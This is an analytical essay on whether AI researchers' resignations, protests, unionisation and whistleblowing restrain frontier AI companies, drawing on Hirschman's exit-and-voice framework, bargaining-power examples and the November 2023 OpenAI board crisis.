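# Employee pressure and competition for safety-minded researchers as a check on AI companies

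## How employees could restrain an AI company

The few companies that train the most capable general AI models depend on a fairly small number of skilled researchers. Many of those researchers think the technology could do serious harm. Some have resigned over it, signed petitions against their employers' decisions, or taken their worries to journalists and legislators. People who follow the industry disagree about whether this restrains the companies. If it does, it is a private check, meaning a restraint that comes from people or firms a company deals with rather than from government.

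A frontier AI company here means one that trains the most capable general AI models. A safety-minded researcher is a technical employee who would give up some pay, speed or status to lower the risk of serious harm from AI. Many researchers don't fit that description, and those who do often disagree about what caution requires.

### The companies

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company, which limited investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, so people with no stake in the profits could stop the business if it strayed from its purpose. In 2025 OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. *The Tragedy of Productivity*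 (2025) attributes both changes to competition, noting that the second removed limits on how much money OpenAI could raise.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic describes itself in its share offering material as a public benefit corporation that exists to secure the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models, as does xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023.

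Several of these companies have acknowledged in writing that competition could undermine safety. OpenAI's charter expresses concern about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites that sentence and notes that each company also has a commercial incentive to beat the others and take their customers.

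### Why a company may do too little about safety

Companies have some ordinary business reasons to be careful. Customers avoid products that hurt them, accidents damage a company's reputation, courts award damages, and regulators react. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, concludes that these incentives are probably weaker for AI than for most products. Buyers cannot easily tell how safe a complex model is, so they cannot reward the safer one. Much of the harm may also fall on people who are not customers.

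Economists call that second problem an externality. Askell and colleagues' example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Such a fault endangers pedestrians, who had no say in the purchase, as well as drivers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an AI example. When someone uses a system to make fake intimate images of another person, the harm falls on the victim and doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

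Suppose another month of testing would cost a company $50 million in lost sales and prevent $200 million of expected harm. The company would bear only $20 million of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. Running the tests would therefore benefit the public but leave the company $30 million worse off.

The market already rewards some safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that a firm which stopped its models from making things up would win customers. Work on rare catastrophes brings no such reward, since customers can hardly notice the absence of a disaster that was unlikely in any given year. A company can therefore be diligent about everyday faults and still neglect the risks that most worry safety-minded researchers. Incentives also depend on a company's place in the supply chain. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models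 one firm that supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product builders to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the supplier may spend too little because it collects only part of the value its safety work creates.

Companies also face pressure to move quickly, because careful testing takes time and the first company to offer a new capability can lock in customers and hire scarce talent ahead of its rivals. Askell and colleagues concede that this argument is open to challenge, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If being first is worth little, companies have less reason to cut corners. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that risky releases can lose a company its users' trust, so caution might be more profitable in the long run. It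 also acknowledges a lack of direct studies of safety spending in the AI market. The case that companies underinvest in safety rests mostly on economic reasoning and evidence from other industries. I think the reasoning is good, but nobody has measured how much they underinvest.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines the two pressures in one model. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going faster improves its own odds of winning the market, but also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin every company. Each of three equal rivals takes into account only a third of that added danger. In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months. A common rule on research effort, chosen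 for the companies' joint benefit, would lengthen this to 69 months.

Those numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. Gan takes the starting assumptions, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, from another group's worked example, and sets the strength of competition so that the companies race as fast as the scenario requires. The qualitative result is what matters for employees. When a single company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the total danger falls much less than it would under a rule for everyone. Employees who get their own company to slow down may therefore reduce the danger only a little. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and no limit on speed.

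### Why the staff might resist

The argument so far assumes that a company pursues only profit. Askell and colleagues make that assumption as a worst case but say they don't find it plausible, because companies consist of people who care what their products do. An engineer who helps build a dangerous system faces its risks along with everyone else, and may feel responsible for it in a way that a distant shareholder does not.

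Employees are also often the only people who know enough to object early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers hold information that outsiders lack about training data, safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal tests. The leading companies also use models internally that are more capable than any the public can try.

AI researchers are hard to replace, or at least were when Belfield (2020) studied the question. *Activism by the AI Community* opens with advice from Hassabis, who said that AI researchers should "vote with their feet" and that there weren't enough of them to go around. Pay was consistent with a shortage. Press reports from 2018 put salary and stock for specialists with little or no industry experience at $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Estimates of the worldwide talent pool ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000 people,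 mainly because people defined the talent so loosely. The paper also cites a small British survey in which 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of tech workers generally. The survey covered AI work of all kinds, so it is weak evidence about frontier companies. Belfield expected the supply of researchers to grow but was unsure whether demand would keep pace, or whether a larger workforce would remain as united.

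### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard terms for this subject come from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways people respond when a firm, an organisation or a country gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can stay and try to improve things by complaining (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that keeps some people inside and arguing when they could leave. For an AI company, exit includes refusing to join as well as resigning, and voice includes complaints to a manager, petitions, open letters and whistleblowing.

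Hirschman argued that exit can undermine voice. When a state school declines, the parents who care most about teaching notice first, and those who can afford it move their children to private schools. The school then loses the people who could have identified its problems and pressed for them to be fixed. Hirschman wrote that voice is "fatally weakened" when an organisation's most valuable members leave. The same could happen at AI companies, since the researchers who worry most about safety may also have the best offers from elsewhere. Each resignation can leave the remaining workforce slightly more content with things as they are.

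Political scientists who later built formal models of the scheme concluded almost the opposite, that management listens to a complaint only if the person complaining could leave. Both effects can operate in the same company. An easy exit makes the threat to leave believable, but it also tempts people to leave without threatening first. In 1993, Hirschman accepted that exit can even set off voice. In East Germany in 1989, the growing number of people leaving the country helped prompt protests by those who wanted to stay.

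Employees also differ from the customers and parents in Hirschman's examples because a manager has power over them. A customer risks very little by complaining, but an employee may look disloyal, so a loyal employee may well say nothing.

### Four channels of pressure

Staff and potential staff can put pressure on a company in four ways.

The most visible way employees can restrain an AI company is by leaving. The company loses their skills and has to spend time finding replacements, and Belfield argued that companies reliant on highly skilled people cannot keep operating with minimal staff. But when someone resigns quietly, management learns little except that the job is vacant. Hirschman observed that people who leave publicly and dramatically come closer to "voice", his term for trying to change an organization from within. A researcher who resigns and publishes the reasons combines voice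 with exit.

Refusing to join is much harder to see, because people don't announce most of the job offers they turn down. But people can organise a refusal. In April 2018, 50 researchers pledged to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean technology university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. The boycott didn't require anyone to give up a job, and KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons.

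Employees can protest inside a company by asking awkward questions at staff meetings, signing petitions, refusing to work on a project or going on strike. In November 2018 some 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment and misconduct. Belfield credits the walkout with helping to end forced arbitration for full-time staff, which had kept their disputes out of court. The walkout was not about AI risk, but it shows that a large technology company will sometimes give in to its employees. Two organisers at Google, writing anonymously that year, warned that staff campaigns against one project after another "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions".

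Finally, employees can inform regulators, legislators, journalists or the public. This can work even if the company doesn't need the employee, because these outsiders have some power of their own over the company, such as the power to investigate it or to stop buying from it. Contracts can block such disclosures. Belfield noted that technology companies widely used non-disclosure agreements, which limit what workers can say in public even after they leave.

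Employees' leverage through any of these channels depends on how the loss they can credibly threaten compares with what the company would give up by yielding.

### Equity, vesting and tender offers

Frontier AI companies give employees much of their pay as equity, meaning shares or rights whose value depends on the share price. Employees usually earn the right to keep this equity over several years, a process called vesting.

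Suppose a researcher joins a company with a grant of 40,000 shares, worth $2 million on paper at $50 each. A quarter of the shares vest each year. After two years the share price has risen to $150, and the researcher considers resigning. The researcher would keep the 20,000 vested shares, now worth $3 million, but forfeit the other 20,000, also worth $3 million. Resigning would cost more than the whole grant was worth at the start, which gives the researcher a reason to stay and possibly to keep quiet.

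If the company is private, the researcher's $3 million is also hard to spend, because the shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Such a company may occasionally arrange a tender offer, in which employees can sell some of their shares to investors. If the next one lets the researcher sell 5,000 shares at $150, the researcher receives $750,000 in cash but has to wait for another tender offer or a stock exchange listing to sell the rest.

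Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, for trading on Nasdaq from the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of about $44 million each, although early employees usually hold far more than recent arrivals. OpenAI was still private in early December, and a listing was only a possibility (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*). Its staff therefore still needed a tender offer or another private sale to turn their shares into cash.

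### How to tell whether pressure worked

Employees protest, and some time later a company does something. It is tempting to connect the two. Four questions help to judge whether the connection is real and whether it amounts to restraint:

1. Did the company's conduct change? A delayed release, a cancelled contract or a new testing budget counts. A statement of concern doesn't count for much until something follows from it.
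2. Was the change towards caution? Employees also want higher pay, a rising share price and the chance to ship what they have built, so a workforce can win a dispute and leave the company less careful than before.
3. Would it have happened anyway? The company may already have planned the change for commercial or legal reasons, or a regulator may have been about to force it.
4. Did it last? Managers can wait for the anger to fade, or for the angriest people to leave, and then go back to the old plan.

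The KAIST boycott may have changed only what the university said in public. KAIST promised within weeks that it wouldn't build weapons, but Belfield describes the promise as a clarification, and the university may never have intended to build any. Such an early promise is also poor evidence of what the university's laboratories would be doing five years later.

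## What optimists, sceptics and reformers claim

Optimists, sceptics and reformers draw different conclusions from the same few protests and resignations. Optimists think researchers already have the power to restrain frontier AI companies and should use it more. Sceptics think the companies have more power over their researchers than the researchers have over them. Reformers think employees could become a real check, but only if the law protects them or their company gives them a formal say in its decisions.

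### The optimists

Roy Bahat, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, made the optimistic case in *Researchers United?*, a Brookings essay from early 2025. He starts with the scarcity of qualified researchers. Most jobs at a company like Airbnb have thousands of qualified candidates, he argues, but training a frontier model takes people who can run clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and who know the mathematics well enough to improve on the best existing system. Many of them have doctorates, which take years to earn, so a company can't quickly recruit more. An accomplished AI technologist once told Bahat that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Bahat accepts that the number has since grown, but thinks that very few people can advance the frontier and that losing them could destroy an AI company.

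The figure of 100 comes from one person's remark, not a count. But standout researchers were earning $5 million a year or more when Bahat wrote, and companies would be unlikely to pay that much for people they could easily replace.

Bahat also argues that these employees want different things than their bosses do, because they hear more criticism from outside, have less pride at stake in changing their minds, and have less reason to maximise the share price at all costs. The last point is weaker now that Anthropic has listed its shares, because its employees held enough equity at the listing to have plenty of reason to care about the price. Some of them may still put safety first.

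Finally, Bahat argues that the people who build a model know which fixes might help and which would backfire, and that they can act much faster than a legislature. Even a recent hire can affect how a team tests a new model. Bahat concludes that these employees are society's first and last line of defence, and reports that executives privately agree.

Bahat points to employees who pushed back against military contracts, asked the US financial regulator to investigate their own company, and pressed executives into creating oversight bodies. Bahat also cites the threat by OpenAI's staff to leave en masse in November 2023, which brought back a chief executive the board had dismissed. That episode is good evidence that employees have power, but poor evidence that they will use it to restrain a company, since the staff overruled the board that was supposed to keep OpenAI to its purpose.

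The essay acknowledges that perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a model. Training one can cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and executives control that money. People who resign get replaced, though Bahat thinks their replacements often have similar ideas. If so, a company can't get rid of the concern by waiting for worried employees to leave.

Researchers who leave can also found their own company. Eight employees left Shockley Semiconductor and set up Fairchild Semiconductor in 1957, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and later Safe Superintelligence. Bahat believes such startups put pressure on the company their founders left. They also add a competitor, and by the logic of Gan's model, each company in a more crowded race takes into account a smaller share of the danger it adds.

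### Belfield's cases and his two explanations

Optimists draw most of their evidence, and a theory, from Haydn Belfield's 2020 study of activism by AI researchers from 2013 to 2019. Belfield groups the cases under three headings.

- **Autonomous weapons.** These are weapons that select and kill targets on their own. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in early 2013, and before the end of the year a United Nations forum that had dealt with landmines and blinding lasers agreed to consider the subject. An open letter of 2015 eventually gathered the signatures of 4,500 AI and robotics researchers. They didn't get a ban, but they did get governments to discuss one.
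- **Ethics and safety.** A 2015 conference in Puerto Rico led to an open letter, with more than 8,000 signatures, that called for safe and beneficial AI. Several thousand researchers signed a set of principles drawn up at Asilomar, California, in 2017. Researchers also helped to set up new institutes and the Partnership on AI, a forum of more than 90 companies and non-profits.
- **Organising inside companies.** In 2018 Google decided, after a staff protest, not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It also dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract. Employees of Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce wrote similar letters that year against work for US immigration agencies, with no clear success.

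Belfield's list of new groups that promote safe AI includes OpenAI. In 2020 OpenAI still looked like a success for the movement, although it had already added its capped-profit company. It is now one of the more doubtful entries if success means lasting change.

Belfield's first explanation for how a few thousand researchers managed this is their shared culture. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their field works, what counts as valid evidence and what policy should aim for. The nuclear scientists and strategists who helped to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences are a standard example. Such a network tends to persuade people when the issue is uncertain and prominent, and when its members can reach decision-makers, have respected data and pursue aims that fit existing institutions. It also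 helps if they get involved before the terms of the debate are settled and are more united than their opponents. AI researchers met most of these conditions. They went to the same few conferences, posted their papers on the same free websites, and had already acted together, for instance by boycotting a journal that charged for access.

The other explanation is bargaining power, a concept Belfield takes from labour economics. He defines it as the ability to impose losses on the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. AI researchers could impose large losses, because an online service needs constant upkeep, whereas a car maker can sell from stock during a strike. A company such as Google also depends on public goodwill, so it is easier to embarrass than a company like Palantir, which sells to a few large clients. The researchers could get similar pay elsewhere.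 Their main weakness was that hardly any belonged to a union.

The power could disappear in different ways under the two explanations. A shared culture weakens as a field grows and fills with people who never attended the same small conferences. Bargaining power weakens if universities train enough replacements, or if companies shift from research to routine implementation, which takes less skill. Belfield's optimism was conditional, because he foresaw all of this and also thought that researchers who favour working with armed forces might be more united than those who oppose it.

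Later optimists have mostly narrowed the claim. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, builds on Belfield and adds that employees matter because governments have little incentive to constrain powerful AI companies, which they want as a source of national strength. Some restraint therefore has to come from inside the companies. Reis concedes that resistance among AI workers seems to have weakened in recent years.

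In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (May 2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that researchers now have great leverage but are automating their own jobs, and will lose that leverage once companies can replace them with chips. Lovely thinks staff have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a military contract, but doesn't expect them to turn a company away from its main aim of building AI that can replace human workers.

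### The sceptics

Laura Nolan resigned from Google over Project Maven, the target of a successful employee campaign. Eight years later, she gave a pessimistic account to the reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026) for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Laura Nolan said that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened employees throughout the technology industry, and that companies think AI may be able to replace engineers. She added that technology staff had never been well organised because employers had usually treated them well.

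Tech Policy Press' *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* puts the layoffs at close to 400,000 since the start of 2025, with more than 150,000 of them in the first months of 2026. But most of those people did not train frontier models. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's management worries about losing researchers and has made no layoffs in years. The claim that companies can replace their staff is convincing for ordinary engineers but much less so for the few people Bahat has in mind.

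Sceptics have better evidence that companies have learned to manage dissent. Laura Nolan said that after Maven, Google closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. When Google agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, it didn't announce the deal to staff, and a DeepMind researcher told a reporter that many colleagues hadn't heard of it. Employees who protest also risk being fired. Lovely recounts that in 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government.

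Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, searched American newspapers from the late 1980s to March 2025 and found 153 actions by workers at Google and Microsoft. The number peaked in the late 2010s and then fell, though Abdalla acknowledges that newspapers may have lost interest. Abdalla argues that victories have also become rarer, partly because companies retaliate more and partly because they now sign contracts with clauses that prevent cancellation under pressure from workers. Pay, benefits and employment status accounted for 28 percent of the actions, and opposition to war or support for Palestinians for 14 percent.

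Other sceptics say the problem starts earlier, with who takes these jobs and what the jobs do to them. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued this in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025). Elmore was writing for effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them have taken jobs at AI companies in the hope of making the companies safer. Elmore wrote that one such person will not influence a company of 1,000 that has duties to investors and a race to win, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way."

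Money is the most obvious way to weaken employee pressure. According to Lovely, when DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed. Selection also matters, because people who think a company's project is immoral don't apply. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff believe in their founder and mission more than people at other AI companies do, although some of them were warming to the idea of organising. That is a rival's opinion, but Bahat also mentions an urge at some companies to hire only "true believers".

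Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at a large grantmaking organisation, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic. In the same post he wrote that the technology such companies build has a significant probability of destroying humanity's future. *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with Elmore, records her one-word response, "Sellout". People who make such a move can defend it with the race argument, which holds that a careful company should stay at the frontier because less careful rivals would otherwise lead. Sceptics say this argument makes worried employees loyal, because each new danger becomes another reason for the careful company to keep up.

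Elmore's critics replied that safety-minded employees can do well-funded research, influence their colleagues, blow the whistle and speak with more authority later. One critic asked what would happen if all the effective altruists left at once. Elmore answered that almost nothing would change at the companies, but that the people who left would be free to say what they now hold back because of contracts, friendships or the hope of being hired again.

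Another reader wondered why the companies pay so much for people who supposedly make no difference. Someone defending Elmore answered that these people may help a company make money without making it safer. This is a serious problem for the optimists, because an employee's leverage comes from their commercial value. If the most worried employees work on safety projects that bring in little revenue, and those whose departure would seriously hurt the company are happy to stay, the company can face little pressure even when talent is scarce and many of its staff are worried.

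### The reformers

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to stop Google's Pentagon deal and left in June 2026 after it was signed. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he asks what the supposed steering from inside had achieved if it couldn't secure one binding provision on such a clear issue. He concludes that society cannot rely on ethically motivated people to stand firm, and that it needs binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that a company can't quietly dissolve, and ultimately legislation.

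Reformers accept much of what the sceptics say about individuals, but they think something can be done about it. Kate Andrias, who teaches labour law at Columbia University, thinks AI engineers have more power than they realise, because they are expensive to hire and hard to replace. In IPS Journal's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it too*, she blames American law for their failure to use it. Employers can delay recognising a union for months or years with legal challenges, and the penalties for illegally firing organisers do almost nothing to deter them. Companies also have no duty to bargain with anyone but their own employees, although contractors, data annotators and cloud workers at many other firms help to build AI systems. Andrias cites Hollywood as evidence that collective power can work, because writers and actors there used strikes and bargaining to win rules on how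 studios may use AI.

Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) studied technology workers' organisers in the United States. They found that the popular picture of a privileged workforce is misleading, and that fragmented and unstable jobs make it hard for people to organise.

A dispute in Britain is testing whether a union can bargain over what a company builds. In May 2026 two unions asked Google DeepMind to recognise them as representatives of its UK staff. Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* reported that their demands included a restored promise not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools, an independent ethics body, and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. According to Fortune (2026), the wider campaign might include "research strikes", in which staff would refuse to work on core products such as the Gemini assistant. Staff would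 give up less by joining a research strike than by resigning, so the company might find the threat easier to believe.

The company declined to recognise the unions for bargaining over "pay, hours and holiday" but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). In November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that settles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 employees would qualify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Steinhorn, who puts the number at 1,200, reports that the company's legal argument is now that employees may negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. If that argument holds, the staff could win recognition and still have no legal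 right to bargain over the issue that made them want a union. American unions have a movement, Bargaining for the Common Good, that tries to use contract negotiations for wider public aims, as a writer in Lawfare notes, but an employer who can limit the agenda can exclude such aims.

Other proposals would give employees a formal role in governing the company. The mildest is a works council, a body of elected employees whom management has to consult. Bahat suggests that such a council could insist on talks with affected groups, or on particular safety procedures, at the right moments. He also suggests that staff elect a member of the board, and asks how that might change a discussion about firing a chief executive. *Shared Code*, by Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein, recommends worker-run committees with a say over decisions that management usually makes, and praises the German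 system, in which employees have seats on company boards. The paper, from the Collective Intelligence Project, also describes a share-based option. When the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, it gave employees a class of stock with ten times the votes of common stock, which will probably give them majority control of the board over time.

Those arrangements depend on a company agreeing to them. *Towards a right to shape AI* (2026) proposes requiring firms with 50 to 1,000 employees to give worker representatives a third of their board seats, on the Swedish model, with a separate rule for larger firms. The representatives couldn't outvote the rest of the board, but they could hear about a deal like Google's before the company signed it.

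None of this guarantees caution, because formal power helps safety only if the people who hold it want safety. The optimists' case depends on the same condition. Schneider, Siddarth and Stein warn that employees may not act in the public interest, especially when a fairly small elite stands to make a lot of money. Bahat tries to reassure anxious staff that sharing power needn't slow a company down and can even speed up its work. That is a good argument for persuading executives to accept a works council, but it should worry anyone who wants the council to slow the company down.

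### When a company gives in

Belfield's definition of bargaining power leads to a simple rule. A company yields to its staff when the chance that they leave, multiplied by what their departure would cost, exceeds the cost of giving them what they want:

chance of departures × cost of those departures > cost of yielding

The chance that matters is the extra chance created by refusing, since some people would have left anyway.

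Here is an example with invented numbers. A frontier AI company can make $300 million in profit from a contract that its staff want it to refuse. A hundred ordinary engineers say they will resign if the company signs. Replacing each one would cost $1 million in recruitment and lost work, and management thinks each has a 20 percent chance of leaving. The expected loss is $20 million, so the company signs. It would sign even if it knew all 100 would leave, because that would cost only $100 million.

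Now suppose a single star researcher, who leads the training of the next model, makes the same threat. Losing them would delay the model by two months and cost $2 billion. With the same 20 percent chance of leaving, the expected loss is $400 million, so the company gives up the contract. The threat works as long as management thinks the chance of leaving is above 15 percent.

| Who threatens to leave | Cost if they all go | Chance of leaving | Expected loss | Cost of yielding | Result |
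|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 engineers, acting separately | $100 million | 20% each | $20 million | $300 million | Company signs |
| One star | $2 billion | 20% | $400 million | $300 million | Company refuses |
| One star, with a government threat | $2 billion | 20% | $400 million | $3.3 billion | Company signs |

The engineers can improve their position by acting together. Suppose the 100 of them are the entire team that keeps the training computers running. Losing 20 would be a nuisance, but losing all 100 in the same week might delay the next model by two months and cost $2 billion. If each decides alone, there is practically no chance that they will all leave at once. If they make a joint pledge, and management thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they will keep it, they have as much leverage as the star. This is the best argument for organising people who could each be replaced.

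Employees could also ask for less. A company won't give up a $300 million contract to avoid an expected loss of $20 million, but it might fund a $5 million testing programme. Even the discouraged DeepMind researcher in Beatrice Nolan's report hoped to use "the little leverage that exists" to get more openness from management, which would cost Google far less than giving up the deal.

Government pressure can change the company's decision. Suppose officials warn that refusing the contract will cost the company all its other government work and many of its customers, a loss of $5 billion. Management thinks there is a 60 percent chance that they mean it. The threat adds $3 billion to the expected cost of yielding to the staff, bringing it to $3.3 billion. The star's departure would cost only $2 billion even if it were certain, so the company signs. Changing that result would take about three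 such stars, with a chance above 55 percent that they would all leave.

When Anthropic refused in early 2026 to accept Pentagon terms allowing "any lawful use" of its models, the Pentagon called the company a "supply chain risk" and told the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Google could then point out that refusing the same terms carried serious legal and business risks. Belfield had described military AI as a game with three players, employees, management and government, who must all agree before anything changes. He thought management and government had been surprised in 2018 to find that employees were players at all. A government that punishes refusal makes it much riskier for management to respect the employees' veto.

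Anthropic refused anyway, which the rule can't explain if it counts only the staff's threats. Executives have their own convictions, and they may also expect a refusal to attract customers and recruits. Companies differ in how much pressure they need, and the rule describes only how much employees can apply.

Turner's account of the Google deal shows how hard it is to check any of this from outside. He had tried to persuade Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini project, to threaten to quit. Dean had publicly opposed autonomous weapons and signed a court brief in support of Anthropic, and Turner believed his departure would be a disaster for the company. Google signed the contract, and Dean stayed. Turner guesses that Dean never made the threat, because otherwise the contract would have contained at least some binding limits. He may be right, but Google would also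 have signed the same contract after hearing the threat if it feared the Pentagon more than it feared losing Dean.

### The questions of fact

Much of the disagreement between the three groups would disappear if people knew the answers to these questions:

- How many employees could a frontier AI company not replace within a few months, and is that number falling as AI takes over more of the research?
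- Are those employees the ones who worry about safety, or do the worried people mostly do work the company could manage without?
- Does valuable equity make people keep quiet, or does it make them rich enough to leave?
- When employees have won, how much did the concession cost the company, and did it last?
- Do people who resign change anything at the company they leave, and do they go on to work somewhere more careful?
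- Have legal protection or formal power ever produced a cautious decision that informal pressure had failed to get?

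## The OpenAI board episode of November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he came back. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. This is the clearest case of employees forcing a frontier AI company to reverse a decision.

### What the board could do

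The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defined AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and the board would decide when the company had reached it. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019 and committed another $10 billion in 2023, but its minority stake was only in the profit-making arm, which was "legally bound to pursue the Nonprofit's mission" (Fortune, 2024).

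The board had six directors. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president and chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, so they had no personal stake in the value of its equity, which employees cared about a great deal.

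Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, this hadn't seemed feasible until several directors left and most of those who remained were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he didn't tell Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

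### Friday to Wednesday

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed the document that dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal on Friday. The only reason it gave was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in doing its job. It gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman. It expected him to stay on as an employee, but he resigned in protest.

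The board's announcement of the dismissal did not mention a specific safety danger, such as a dangerous model, a failed test or a reckless release. Press reports that weekend described a quarrel over how fast OpenAI was commercialising its technology (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*), but the directors had not given that as their reason.

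By Saturday the directors were negotiating. The Verge reported that they had agreed "in principle" to resign and bring Altman back, according to a timeline in Fortune (2023), but they didn't do so that weekend. Murati and other senior executives wanted the board to resign. At one meeting, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, according to Sutskever's testimony. A nonprofit meant to make AGI go well could, in principle, serve that purpose by closing a company that was making it go badly. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

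The directors also explored a merger with Anthropic that weekend. Toner told her colleagues about a proposal that would also have Anthropic take over OpenAI's leadership, though Sutskever didn't know which side had approached the other. Anthropic's leaders joined a call and were excited about the idea, but they raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was very unhappy about the proposal, but he recalled that the other directors were much more open to it.

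On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The board refused to reinstate him and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. In a second statement, it said that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati refused to sign the statement. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, describes the 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman asked whether it was time to send the board a letter from employees. Murati replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors didn't care if everyone quit and simply didn't want Altman in charge of AGI.

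Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. He also offered a job there to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

The letter became public on Monday, November 20. The signatories wrote that the directors' conduct had "made it clear you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They threatened to join Altman at Microsoft "imminently" unless the directors reinstated him and Brockman, appointed two new lead independent directors, and all resigned. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, after writing publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

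About 500 people had signed when the letter came out. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported that 738 of about 770 employees had signed by 5:10 p.m. Eastern time. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* reported 747 signatures by the end of the day, which left about 23 employees who hadn't signed. If OpenAI employed at least 50 safety-minded researchers, most of them must have signed.

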